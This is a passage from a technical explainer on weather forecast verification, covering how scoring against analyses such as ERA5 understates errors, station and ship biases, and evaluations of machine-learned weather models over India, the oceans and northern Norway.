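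*Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* (Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo, 2015) uses the same expansion. The analysis error variance makes the measured error too large, while the covariance between forecast and analysis errors makes it too small. The covariance term is larger if the correlation between the two errors is more than half the ratio of analysis error to forecast error.

In the following example, forecasts are equally accurate in two regions, but the analysis is much worse in one of them.

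| | Well-observed region | Sparsely observed region |
|---|---|---|
| True forecast error (K) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Analysis error (K) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Correlation between the errors | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Forecast error variance | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Plus analysis error variance | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Minus twice the covariance | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| Measured MSE | 3.85 | 1.45 |
| Measured RMSE (K) | 1.96 | 1.20 |

The forecasts for the sparsely observed region appear nearly 40% more accurate, although they are no better. Area weighting does not correct this, because it gives full weight to the sparse region's RMSE, which is too low. If the two regions have equal areas, the area-weighted RMSE is 1.63 K instead of 2.0 K.

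The correlation arises during data assimilation. In the simplest case, with one observation, the system moves the background part of the way towards it:

analysis = background + K × (observation − background)

The weight *K* is between 0 and 1. Suppose the background is 3 K too cold and the observation is accurate. With *K* = 0.8, the analysis is 0.6 K too cold, and a verifier who scores the background against it finds an error of 2.4 K. Without an observation, *K* is 0, the analysis is also 3 K too cold, and the verifier finds no error.

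The analysis is most accurate when *K* is *B*/(*B* + *R*), where *B* and *R* are the error variances of the background and the observation. The mean square difference between background and analysis is then *K*² × (*B* + *R*), which equals *K* × *B*. The verifier therefore measures *K* times the true mean square error, which is 80% of the true value where observations have a weight of 0.8 and 10% where they have a weight of 0.1.

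That result applies only to the background, which is usually a forecast of a few hours. Longer forecasts develop new errors unrelated to the later analysis, so the correlation weakens. But steady faults in the model can remain hidden at every lead time. If the model makes a desert 1 K too cold every night and no thermometer readings correct it, the analysis will also be 1 K too cold, and even a ten-day forecast will appear to have no average error.

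Bowler (2007), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, estimated how quickly the correlation fades. He took global forecasts from the Met Office, the British weather service, for the winter of 2006/07, and compared their wind speeds about 1.5 km up with weather balloons and with the analysis. Even after he removed the estimated effect of errors in the balloon data, the RMSE was higher against the balloons than against the analysis. Either the balloons were less accurate than he had assumed, or the forecasts and the analysis shared errors. A fit based on the second explanation gave an analysis error of 0.6 m/s and these correlations:

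| Lead time (hours) | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

With these values, a 12-hour forecast with a true error of 2 m/s would have a measured error of 1.54 m/s, which is 23% too low. For a 72-hour forecast with a true error of 4 m/s, the measured error would be 3.84 m/s, which is 4% too low. Scoring against an analysis is therefore most misleading in the first day or two of a forecast.

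The figures vary with the quantity and the centre. Bowler notes that Simmons and Hollingsworth found correlations of about 0.5 or less at one day for the height of the 500 hPa surface. His own estimates come from balloon launch sites, which are among the best observed places in the world. The analysis error is probably larger than 0.6 m/s over most of the tropical oceans, and nobody can repeat his calculation there without balloons.

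### Station errors work the other way

Errors in station reports are usually independent of the forecast, so there is no covariance to subtract and they can only raise the measured error. If station errors, including representativeness error, are 1.0 K in the well-observed region and 1.5 K in the sparse one, the forecasts in the example have measured errors of 2.24 K and 2.50 K. The sparse region now looks worse, although the forecasts are again equally accurate in both regions.

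The two scores put the true error between 1.96 and 2.24 K in the well-observed region, a range narrow enough to be useful, and between 1.20 and 2.50 K in the sparse region. Where there are no stations, the verifier has only the lower score.

Errors in the verifying data that are independent of the forecast errors add the same amount to every model's mean square error, so they make differences between models harder to detect but do not favour any model. When forecasts are scored against an analysis, the covariance between forecast and analysis errors can differ considerably between models, so it can change their ranking.

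Bowler and colleagues point out that station errors that persist over time can become correlated with forecast errors. If a thermometer reads 2 K too high all week, data assimilation may warm the forecast's starting state on Monday, and the warm forecast will then appear accurate when checked against the same thermometer on Tuesday. A machine-learned model trained on the station's records could also learn the error.

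A verifier who knows the size of the observation errors can subtract their variance from the measured mean square error. Bowler (2008), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification of MOGREPS*, brought together several methods of allowing for these errors to judge how much they matter when verifying the Met Office's ensemble forecasts. The size of the errors is hard to estimate. One method compares pairs of observations at different distances apart to estimate how much two instruments at the same place would differ. It needs stations that are close together, so it is least reliable for isolated ones.

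### Whose analysis to use

Each forecasting centre chooses the data for its own analysis. WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification Final Report* (2012) acknowledges that scores against analyses are therefore not standardised across centres. A verifier comparing two centres can score both against one centre's analysis, score each against its own, or use a third analysis.

Scoring two models against one centre's analysis favours that centre's model. Suppose a second model also has a true error of 2.0 K in both regions of the example, but its errors correlate with the first centre's analysis errors at only 0.1 in the well-observed region and 0.3 in the sparse one.

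| Measured against the first centre's analysis (K) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Well-observed region | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| Sparsely observed region | 1.20 | 2.11 |

The models are equally good, but the first appears to be 0.9 K better where there are few observations. The second would have the same advantage if both were scored against its own centre's analysis. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared AIFS with the IFS using the IFS's analysis. The effect is harder to predict in that comparison because ECMWF had trained AIFS on both ERA5 and its operational analyses (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*), so AIFS may have learned some of the same errors.

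Scoring each model against its own analysis rewards a centre for ignoring observations, although it seems more even-handed. Suppose a background has an error of 2 K and an observation has an error of 1 K. The best weight for the observation is 0.8, which gives an analysis error of 0.9 K and a background error of 1.8 K when measured against that analysis. Halving the weight raises the analysis error to 1.3 K but lowers the measured error of the same background to 0.9 K. A presentation from NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, warns that errors are underestimated both in regions without data and where data assimilation gives observations little weight.

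The third choice is an analysis from a centre that made none of the forecasts. Puthiyaveettil and colleagues used a Japanese reanalysis in this way to compare ECMWF, German and American models. This removes the most obvious advantage, but some may remain because centres use many of the same satellites and their models have similar weaknesses.

Comparing the centres' analyses with one another gives some idea of how uncertain they are. The same formula applies:

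mean square difference = variance of first error + variance of second error − 2 × covariance

If two analyses each have an error of 1.5 K and the errors are independent, they differ by about 2.1 K. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, they differ by only 1.2 K. A large difference is clear evidence of a problem because, whatever the correlation, at least one analysis must have an error of half the difference or more. A small difference may mean that both are accurate or that both are wrong in the same way. According to the NOAA presentation, Simmons and Hollingsworth used differences between ECMWF and Met Office analyses in their work on analysis error. A third source with independent errors would make it possible to estimate each one's error separately.

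The WMO group had asked for studies of these differences because it expected the uncertainty to vary by region and by quantity. The Met Office and the Japan Meteorological Agency did the studies, and the group thought the results useful enough to ask for summaries for users of the scores.

Bowler and colleagues propose a correction that works within a single centre. Some centres run data assimilation many times with small random changes, which produces a set of different analyses. The centre uses the spread of the set to estimate its analysis error. The verifier scores the forecast against a randomly chosen member of the set instead of the average. This adds the analysis error variance to the measured mean square error. If the analysis is optimal and the forecast is the background, that variance is exactly the amount by which scoring against the average underestimates the forecast's mean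 square error.

In the earlier example, adding 0.25 and 2.25 K² to the two measured mean squared errors raises the RMSE from 1.96 to 2.02 K in the well-observed region and from 1.20 to 1.92 K in the sparse one, both close to the true 2.0 K. But the correction depends on how accurately the centre estimates its own error. If the spread in the sparse region were 0.75 K instead of 1.5 K, the corrected RMSE would be 1.42 K, and few observations would be available to reveal the mistake.

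Bowler and colleagues call their conditions "rather restrictive", but they find that a random member usually gives better results than the average even when the conditions do not quite hold. The method suits short forecasts best. Suppose a ten-day forecast has an error of 4 K that is unrelated to an analysis error of 1.5 K. The ordinary score is then 4.3 K, which is already slightly too high, and the correction raises it to 4.5 K.

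### Models trained on ERA5 and scored on ERA5

Developers train most machine-learned weather models to produce forecasts as close as possible to ERA5. *Learning from nature* (2025), which studies a model trained without any analysis, explains that relationships from the physical model fill the gaps between sparse observations in such datasets, and that machine-learned systems learn these relationships. Models trained on ERA5 also learn its systematic errors.

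Suppose ERA5 is 1 K too warm in a remote valley. A machine-learned model has learned the same bias, and a newer physics-based model does not have it. Both models also have random errors of 2 K. For simplicity, ERA5 and the local station have no random errors.

| RMSE (K) | Against ERA5 | Against an accurate station |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned model | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Physics-based model | 2.24 | 2.00 |

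The ranking depends entirely on the reference. ERA5 is most likely to keep such a bias where it has few observations to correct it, so the advantage would be largest where a verifier has no station to detect the bias with.

Early tests also gave machine-learned models better initial conditions. An operational forecast that begins at midnight uses an analysis with observations up to 03:00, whereas ERA5's midnight state includes observations up to 09:00. Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023), in *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, objected that a model trained on, started from and scored against ERA5 has an unfair advantage over the IFS, which ECMWF did not design to predict ERA5.

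To provide an alternative, they assembled MADIS2020, a set of more than 700 million hourly observations from airports and regional networks in 2020. It contains temperature, wind speed and dewpoint, the temperature at which the air's moisture would begin to condense. Each region has at least a million observations of each quantity, but coverage is densest in North America and Europe.

Ramavajjala and Mitra first compared the observations with ERA5 itself. The RMSE for wind was similar in every region, but for temperature and dewpoint it was higher in Asia and the global South. The higher temperature error is particularly surprising in the tropics, where temperature varies so little that one would expect smaller errors in degrees. They expect any model trained on ERA5 to have the same regional pattern.

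Errors in ERA5 explain only part of the difference. Instruments in poorer countries may be less accurate, and high ground in Asia increases the mismatch between stations and grid boxes. The quality checks could also have affected the regions differently. Some stations were too isolated to compare with neighbours, so Ramavajjala and Mitra removed any temperature or dewpoint more than 20 °C from the ERA5 value, a limit loose enough to leave many faulty readings in the data.

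ERA5 also has regional errors where stations are plentiful. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) maps the differences between ERA5 and station temperatures for one midnight in August 2023. ERA5 was too warm in the southern United States and too cold in the north, and the IFS's analysis had a similar pattern. Surface analyses can be inaccurate even where the network is dense, because the system may give station temperatures little weight or be unable to represent local conditions.

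### FourCastNet's lead disappears

Ramavajjala and Mitra then used the dataset to test FourCastNet, an early machine-learned model from NVIDIA, against the IFS. They trained their own version to produce hourly forecasts out to two days. It had clearly lower errors than the IFS for temperature, dewpoint and wind when scored against ERA5, but the two models' errors were nearly identical in every region and at every lead time when scored against the stations.

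This result became a warning against relying on ERA5 alone, but the two tests differed in their starting states as well as their references. In the first, FourCastNet started from the main version of ERA5, on a 31 km grid. In the second, Ramavajjala and Mitra used the average of ERA5's ensemble, on a 63 km grid, to imitate the poorer starting states available in daily forecasting, because downloading the operational analyses would have taken too long. This made the forecasts noticeably worse. They could have separated the effect of the starting state from that of the reference by also scoring the second set of forecasts against ERA5.

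Noise in the station reports would also have narrowed the gap. If FourCastNet had an error of 1.5 K and the IFS 1.8 K, FourCastNet's would be 17% lower. Independent station errors of 2 K would raise the measured errors to 2.50 and 2.69 K, reducing the difference to 7%. Noise cannot remove a lead, so the starting state, the reference or both must have contributed. The study shows that a lead on ERA5 may not survive in practice, but it does not show how much of FourCastNet's lead came from being scored on its own training data.

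Later models have done better at stations. Jin and colleagues found that Aurora beat the IFS on temperature and wind at the WeatherReal stations. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms the IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times, and the SEEPS results for European rain gauges are consistent with this. It is no longer plausible that machine-learned models lead only because verifiers score them against ERA5, but these results don't show whether they lead by as much where ERA5 has few observations.

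*WeatherNext 3* shows that the choice of reference still matters. Its developers compared it with the ensemble version of AIFS and scored each model against the analysis it had started from, because even two versions of ECMWF's analysis differ in how they are interpolated. They acknowledge that part of WeatherNext 3's advantage near the surface comes from the interpolation and the choice of reference. It remained ahead on most variables after they allowed for this, and they used stations to avoid the ambiguity.

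### India during the monsoon

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven machine-learned models over India, where convection makes forecasting difficult. They scored the models' temperature and wind forecasts for 2022 against 458 Indian weather service stations, ERA5 and ECMWF's high-resolution IFS. The models were FourCastNet and a later version of it, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and AIFS.

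Average errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Each model also tended to do best against the data its developers had used for training. Six of the seven had their lowest errors against ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on output from many models, did best against the IFS. GraphCast did best against ERA5 for the first day and against the IFS after that, probably because its developers had finished its training on IFS data.

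This pattern is good evidence that models learn the peculiarities of a particular analysis. The 15 to 45% gap is weaker evidence that ERA5 makes forecasts look too accurate, because station errors would produce a gap even if ERA5 were perfect. If a forecast had an RMSE of 1.5 K against ERA5, independent station errors of about 0.9 to 1.6 K would make its RMSE against stations 15 to 45% higher, and representativeness errors of that size are common.

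Gupta and colleagues also report that errors against stations and ERA5 differed by a factor of about two at 15 days. That is hard to reconcile with their own range of 15 to 45%. Random station errors are also an unlikely explanation, because they should matter less as forecast errors grow. A steady bias shared by the models and ERA5 could explain some of the gap.

The rainfall results avoid some of these problems. Gupta and colleagues compared daily rain from GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS with Indian rain gauges. The models produced light rain too often and heavy rain (above 50 mm a day) too rarely. Their distribution of daily totals agreed closely with ERA5, so scoring against ERA5 would have hidden the shortfall in heavy rain. GraphCast and AIFS forecasts also correlated more strongly with ERA5 than with the gauges, although ERA5 uses no rainfall data from India. Rain gauges tend to catch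 too little rain, so gauge error cannot explain why the models produced heavy rain less often than the gauges recorded it.

Some regions are harder for an analysis than India. The 458 stations average one per roughly 7,200 square kilometres, which is much denser than GBON requires. ERA5 could differ more from reality in central Africa, but no one could measure the difference this way.

### Learning from observations

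One response to these problems is to train models on the observations themselves. *WeatherNext 3* still starts from an analysis, but its developers also trained it to predict temperature and dewpoint at about 5,000 airports and 15,000 other stations, as well as at ships and buoys. They withheld a random 5% of the stations for testing. At the withheld airports, its error for short-range temperature forecasts, measured with a score for probability forecasts, was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For wind, which it had not learned from stations, the error was about 5% lower. Learning from stations probably explains much of the difference between the two improvements.

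Training on stations gave early versions strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas, where there were few observations to learn from. To correct this, the developers added 2,000 artificial stations at random places every hour and filled them with values from ERA5 or the IFS. The biases became much smaller, and the results at the withheld stations did not get worse.

Those stations could hardly have revealed the biases, because a random 5% of a network has the same gaps as the other 95%. A model could fail badly in the Andes and still have an excellent score. The repair also brings back the original problem, because over the Andes the model has now learned largely from an analysis, and scoring it there against the same analysis would not show whether the analysis is right.

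FuXiWeather2 produces its own analysis by combining observations with its own six-hour forecast, as a physics-based centre does, but it uses neural networks both to make the forecast and to combine it with the observations. Xu and colleagues trained it to match ERA5 everywhere and, with a smaller weight, to match station, ship and balloon observations where they existed, so ERA5 was the only training target in grid boxes without observations.

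FuXiWeather2 did better than the IFS on 91% of the measures in forecasts out to ten days when each was scored against its own analysis. Its forecasts of the 500 hPa height stayed useful for 9.75 days, compared with 9.25 for the IFS. The advantage could be partly artificial, since a smoother analysis is easier to predict.

Xu and colleagues also tested 12-hour forecasts against observations. They tested forecasts rather than analyses because both systems had already used the observations to make their analyses, so that comparison would have proved little. FuXiWeather2 had smaller errors than the IFS near the surface and in the lower atmosphere, but larger errors higher up. Against the systems' own analyses, it had done better for temperature, wind and humidity at nearly all heights and lead times. The two tests therefore agree on its lead near the surface and in the lower atmosphere, but not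 higher up.

The best check of FuXiWeather2 used satellite data from a commercial company, YunYao, that none of the systems being compared had used. The satellites measure how the atmosphere bends navigation signals, which depends on pressure, temperature and humidity, and they cover the Earth much more evenly than stations do. Below about 9 km, FuXiWeather2's analysis was closer to these measurements than ERA5 or the IFS and GFS analyses. All four had a similar bias relative to the measurements in the lowest 1.5 km. Either the satellite data are biased there, or all four analyses are wrong in the same direction, which comparing them with one another would not have revealed.

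### Forecasting without an analysis

A few systems make forecasts without an analysis as input. Aardvark takes only observations, but Allen and colleagues used ERA5 to train it. ECMWF's GraphDOP model uses no analysis even in training. It takes in 12 hours of observations from satellites, stations, balloons, aircraft and ships, and learns to predict what the same instruments will measure next. It can then forecast the weather anywhere, including places without instruments.

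*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) scored GraphDOP against observations for June 2022. For temperature near the ground in the northern extratropics, GraphDOP's RMSE started at 1.8 K. The IFS's RMSE, on an equally fine grid, started at 2.4 K and did not match GraphDOP's until day four. For wind near the ground, GraphDOP was better out to day ten. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were similar for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better.

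GraphDOP's impressive temperature result probably includes a good deal of local correction. It was trained on station reports, so it could learn that a station in a valley is usually colder than its surroundings, and the IFS could not. Removing steady local differences of about 1.6 K from the IFS's forecasts would reduce its error from 2.4 to 1.8 K. Allen and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the IFS when they compared it with Aardvark, which is a fairer test of the forecasts themselves.

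The surface scores also cover only the northern extratropics, which have most of the world's stations. Boucher and colleagues do give tropical results for the upper air, where GraphDOP did especially well in the first five days for temperature at 850 hPa and the height of the 500 hPa surface. Its errors were larger in winter, which they attribute partly to less predictable weather and partly to a lack of observations that represent winter conditions, such as snow. A shortage of observations can therefore weaken such a model even in a well-observed region.

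ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype version of AIFS that is trained only on observations and produces forecasts within minutes of the latest observations arriving. It works through the last 30 hours of data in six-hour steps to establish a starting state. ECMWF runs the prototype every day on grids of about 100 and 30 km.

A model of this kind cannot inherit errors from ERA5, so a good score against an analysis would be more convincing from it than from a model trained on that analysis. A poor score would be harder to interpret, because if the model were right about a remote valley and ERA5 were wrong, the verifier would count the difference as the model's error.

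Observations are the natural reference for such a model, but using them means that the uneven station network again affects scoring, and now training too. Developers who minimise the average error over all station reports are minimising a pooled score. If one change to a model would reduce errors in Ohio and another would reduce them equally in Chad, training would favour the first because Ohio has far more reports. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists sparse coverage among the main obstacles to forecasting directly from observations. Density weighting during training could give Chad's few stations more influence, but it would have the same limits as in scoring.

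GraphDOP predicts what satellite instruments will measure, so a verifier can compare its predictions with the actual measurements over the Pacific or the Sahara without using an analysis. But many of these instruments respond to a deep layer of air and are much less sensitive to the lowest part of the atmosphere, so a forecast could match their measurements well and still be several degrees wrong at the ground.

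## Oceans, polar regions and deserts

Few instruments measure the weather on the open ocean, near the poles or in deserts. At sea, satellites make up for much of this shortage, and recent tests of wave forecasts cover most ice-free water. There is much less evidence about wind and temperature over Antarctica and the deserts, and a widely used rainfall score excludes very dry places.

### Buoys, ships and islands

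Four kinds of platform report the weather at the sea surface.

| Platform | Where most of them are | What they usually measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moored buoys | Off North America and Europe, and in lines across the tropical oceans | Wind, pressure, air and sea temperature, often waves |
| Drifting buoys | Wherever currents carry them | Sea temperature, often pressure, seldom wind |
| Ships | Trade routes, mainly in the northern hemisphere | Wind, pressure, temperature, humidity |
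| Island stations | Scattered through the tropics, rare in the Southern Ocean | The same as stations on land |

Verifiers can therefore check pressure forecasts in some places where they have no wind reports.

Far fewer platforms can check a weather forecast than the total suggests. WMO's *The Global Ocean Observing System 2025 Status Report released* (2025) puts the network at about 10,000 platforms, but this includes nearly 4,000 Argo floats, which measure the temperature and salinity of the water below the surface. GOOS's *Ocean Observing System Report Card 2023* (2023) also lists tsunami buoys and sea-level gauges among the networks, and most of those don't measure the weather either. (GOOS, the Global Ocean Observing System, is the international programme that coordinates them.)

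GOOS (2025) counts more than 120,000 observations a day from all its networks, whereas the hourly stations in the public WeatherReal set alone would send about 208,000 temperature reports a day. According to IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, forecasters receive 15 times fewer data points from the sea than from land. Because the sea covers about 2.4 times as much of the Earth as land does, its data are about 36 times sparser per unit area. GOOS identifies the Southern Ocean as the least observed ocean. WMO reports that observations from drifting buoys and ships are declining.

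Moored buoys also need ships to service them. GOOS's *Ocean Observing System Report Card 2021* (2021) recorded 14 moored buoys in the tropical Pacific as lost or out of action because pandemic restrictions on research ships hindered their replacement. Tropical wind scores from before and after these outages are not fully comparable because the buoy network changed.

Ship reports are also biased because captains avoid storms. Suppose a wind forecast has an RMSE of 2 m/s on ordinary days and 6 m/s in storms, which occur 5% of the time. The true RMSE is 2.37 m/s. If ships avoid four out of five storms, storms make up only about 1% of their reports, and the measured RMSE falls to 2.08 m/s.

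The bias in ship reports is harder to correct in practice because captains avoid the storms that forecasters predict. If a predicted storm never forms, the ships that would have reported calm weather have gone another way, so nobody records the false alarm. Ships still encounter and report storms that nobody predicted. Ship reports can therefore make forecasts look too accurate on average while exaggerating the share of storms that forecasters miss.

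Instruments at sea also sit at different heights, and wind speed increases with height. Models forecast the wind at 10 m, so verifiers have to convert the readings. A common approximation over open water is

wind at 10 m = measured wind × ln(10 / z₀) / ln(height / z₀)

where z₀, the roughness of the sea surface, is about 0.0002 m. A reading of 10 m/s becomes 10.9 m/s if it comes from a buoy's instrument at 4 m, and 9.1 m/s if it comes from a ship's mast at 30 m. Without the correction, the ship would report a wind about 20% stronger than the buoy in the same weather.

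### Satellite winds and waves

A scatterometer is a satellite radar that measures wind over the sea. It sends pulses down at an angle, and ripples a few centimetres long scatter part of each pulse back. Stronger winds make the surface rougher, which strengthens the echo. The echo also depends on whether the radar points along the wind or across it, so the instrument measures each patch of sea from several directions, and software finds the wind speed and direction that best fit all the echoes. Often two or more directions fit almost equally well, and the software usually uses a model forecast to choose between them. Heavy rain can distort the measurement, and the echo changes little once winds are very strong.

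An altimeter points its radar straight down. A calm sea reflects the whole pulse almost at once, but on a rough sea the crests reflect it slightly earlier than the troughs, which stretches the echo. The amount of stretch gives the significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. The strength of the echo gives the wind speed, though not its direction. An altimeter measures only a narrow strip beneath the satellite, whereas a scatterometer covers a band hundreds of kilometres wide.

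Satellite wave measurements still depend on buoys for calibration. *Current effects on wind generated waves near an Ocean Eddy Dipole* (2025) explains that the European Space Agency's wave record starts from a reference satellite calibrated against in-situ measurements, which are treated as the truth. The finished record was checked only against in-situ measurements taken more than 200 km from the coast. Few of the instruments that far out are in the Southern Ocean, which has some of the highest waves in the world, so the satellite record there depends largely on calibration done elsewhere. Assuming that this calibration holds in the Southern Ocean is fairly safe for ordinary waves, because the physics of the radar echo is the same everywhere, but less safe for extreme waves.

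*SCAWaveNet* (2025) tests a neural network that estimates wave height from navigation signals reflected off the sea. Against American buoys, one version had an RMSE of 0.42 m and an average error of less than a centimetre. The paper also takes ERA5's agreement with those buoys as confirmation that ERA5 is a reliable reference for waves. That is reasonable near the buoys, but ERA5 could be less accurate where there are no buoys to check it against.

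Uneven sampling also affects satellite data. The tracks of a satellite in a near-polar orbit converge towards the poles, so it passes over a square kilometre at 60° latitude about twice as often as over one at the equator. Weighting every altimeter reading equally therefore overweights high latitudes. Weighting the readings by area corrects this easily, because satellites leave no gaps as large as those between stations.

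Buoys and satellites also measure wind at very different intervals. *A multiresolution weather dataset for the Southwestern South Atlantic (2017-2018)* (2025) compares the two off Itajaí in southern Brazil. The satellite carried an imaging radar, and the researchers converted its echoes to wind speed with a formula developed for scatterometers. It provided 104 images, taken six days apart, and its winds agreed well with the buoy's. The buoy supplied 15,497 usable hourly readings, nearly 90% of the possible total for the two years. A regional weather model had an RMSE of 2.5 m/s against those readings and produced strong winds less often than the buoy recorded them. The model was reconstructing past weather rather than forecasting, but an error of that size in strong winds would matter to anyone who used it to judge forecasts nearby.

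### How well marine forecasts do

ECMWF checks its sea forecasts against buoys every day and collects wave forecasts from other centres to compare them for WMO. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report that errors in its wave height forecasts had reached a new low at several lead times, while wind errors were close to their lowest. These long-term records use only buoys in the northern hemisphere. In the three-day comparison between centres, ECMWF led for wave height and wave period outside the tropics, but its lead was less clear in the tropics.

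The same report compares a model version introduced in November 2024 with its predecessor. Its scorecard marks wave heights as clearly better in most comparisons with analyses, but in hardly any comparisons with observations. There may be too few buoys to detect a small improvement, or the new version's forecasts may agree better with its own analyses without being much closer to the real waves. The buoy data don't show which explanation is right, but the comparison with analyses alone would have made the improvement look much more certain.

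Altimeters allow a more global test. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, extended AIFS to forecast waves and compared it with ECMWF's physics-based wave model from May to August 2024. The machine-learned model's errors in significant wave height were about 10% lower several days ahead, equivalent to roughly one extra day of lead time. Its forecasts were more accurate across most of the world's oceans, and comparisons with buoys in the northern hemisphere showed a similar gain. ECMWF (2026) put its first machine-learned wave forecasts into daily use on 12 May 2026.

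The altimeter data make this result much more convincing than buoy data alone would. May to August is the calmer part of the year in the North Atlantic and North Pacific, so the northern buoy data mostly exclude the season of high waves. The altimeters also covered the Southern Ocean in winter. A full year of data would still be better, since the test included no northern winter storms.

In the same test, AIFS did worse than the physics-based model near the edge of the sea ice, where waves die out over a short distance and a model trained to minimise squared error tends to smooth the change. A version that also forecasts sea ice did better there. AIFS also produced too few of the strongest winds, but not too few of the highest waves, probably because Hahner and colleagues had trained it on waves calculated from corrected winds. A good wave score is therefore weak evidence that the wind forecast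 was right.

Another approach is to correct the wind forecasts themselves. *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds* (2025) uses recent reports from ships, buoys, tide gauges and coastal stations to adjust forecasts from the American GFS over the Atlantic. The corrections reduced errors at every lead time out to 48 hours. The system can produce a wind forecast for any point, but its corrections, like the local ones tested on land, are best supported near observations.

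Tropical cyclones are an exception to the shortage of data, because forecasters track every one, largely with satellite images. In the latest year, the IFS's three-day forecasts of cyclone position had an average error of just under 150 km, the lowest so far. Haiden and colleagues attribute this partly to model upgrades and partly to a season of more predictable storms. AIFS forecast the tracks more accurately than the IFS. These scores cover all ocean basins but are weighted by number of storms rather than by area, so busy basins such as the western North Pacific influence them most.

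### Polar stations

In the Arctic, most stations are on coasts and in settlements. In Antarctica, most are at research bases near the coast, with a few bases and automatic stations in the interior. The sea ice has only drifting instruments and occasional expeditions.

Polar weather also causes wrong and missing measurements. Ice can slow or stop a wind sensor, which then reports light winds during a storm, and the verifier counts a correct forecast as an error. Snow buries low instruments. Solar panels produce nothing during the polar night, and a station that fails in autumn may not be repaired until summer. Reports are therefore missing more often in winter. Suppose forecasts have an RMSE of 4 degrees in the winter half of the year and 2 degrees in the summer half. The RMSE for the year is 3.2 degrees, but it falls to 2.8 if half the winter reports are missing. WMO's rule that a station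 must supply 90% of its data each month excludes months with long failures, but it doesn't replace the missing winter reports.

Global scores also give polar regions much less weight than their share of the grid boxes. On a quarter-degree grid, a box is about 28 km wide at the equator but under 5 km wide at 80° latitude. The regions beyond the polar circles contain 26% of the grid's rows but only 8% of the Earth's surface. An unweighted average over the grid would therefore give them about three times as much weight as their area justifies.

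Verifiers correct for the crowding of grid points near the poles by weighting each point by the cosine of its latitude, as forecasting centres also do. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) uses these weights to score a set of machine-learned models, two of which have no values for the southernmost row of the ERA5 grid. All 1,440 points in that row are at the South Pole, where the cosine is zero, so leaving them out does not change the score.

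Even a correctly weighted global score can hide poor polar forecasts. If the RMSE is 2 degrees everywhere and rises to 3 degrees beyond the polar circles, the global RMSE rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 degrees. Assessing polar forecasts therefore requires a separate polar score.

### Twelve stations in northern Norway

Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) provide such a score for wind in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, published in September. They tested the IFS, GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, a newer version of NVIDIA's model, at 12 stations between 68 and 71°N. They scored one forecast a day from each model from 2016 to 2022, at six-hour intervals out to three days.

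| RMSE of wind speed (m/s) | IFS | FourCastNet 3 | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stations | 2.89 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| Against stations, observed wind of 10.8 m/s or more | 6.05 | 5.77 | 6.01 |
| Against ERA5 at the same places | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.14 |

The IFS had the smallest error at the stations, by a slight margin, and the largest against ERA5, which had supplied the training data for both machine-learned models. ERA5 had an RMSE of 2.71 m/s at the stations, and its winds were 0.89 m/s too weak on average. A forecast that matched ERA5 exactly would therefore have scored only about 6% better than the IFS. An Arctic reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid had a lower RMSE of 2.41 m/s. Much of the error measured at these stations probably comes from fjords and ridges that a coarse grid can't represent.

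The study has 366,585 pairs of forecasts and observations, but they come from only 12 stations, a small sample of places. Chen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals in two ways. When they resampled blocks of seven days and kept all the stations, the interval for the IFS's lead over GraphCast was 0.03 to 0.06 m/s. When they resampled the stations instead, it was −0.07 to 0.16 m/s. The IFS was therefore better at these 12 sites during those years, but GraphCast might well have been better at 12 others. The IFS's lead over FourCastNet 3 was more robust, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.135 m/s, though the lower end is almost zero.

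One station, Fakken, accounts for most of the difference in average RMSE between the IFS and GraphCast. At Fakken, which is on an exposed coastal ridge, GraphCast's RMSE was 5.15 m/s and the IFS's was 4.69 m/s. That gap of 0.46 m/s contributes nearly 0.04 m/s to the average difference of 0.044 m/s over the 12 stations.

The comparison also treated the models differently, in ways that could easily change such small gaps. The machine-learned models started from ERA5, which gave them an advantage. Chen and colleagues used IFS forecasts on a quarter-degree grid, which is coarser than the model's own grid. They also used a single random forecast from FourCastNet 3, although averaging several would probably have lowered its RMSE. The study is good evidence that machine-learned models are competitive for wind at sites like these, but it can't establish a general ranking.

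Errors were lowest at Bardufoss, in a sheltered valley, where every model had an RMSE below 1.8 m/s. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be partly luck. A coarse model treats the area as high-friction mountains and so forecasts weak winds, while the valley's winds are weak because it is sheltered. Relative to the station's low average wind speed, the errors were among the largest in the study.

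In strong winds, all three models' forecasts were about 5 m/s too weak on average. Part of this error comes from how the test selects cases. When a model forecasts 10 m/s, the actual wind is sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker, so a test that keeps only the windy outcomes makes even an unbiased forecast look too weak. FourCastNet 3's lead in these cases is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model gives better warnings, because the test leaves out false alarms.

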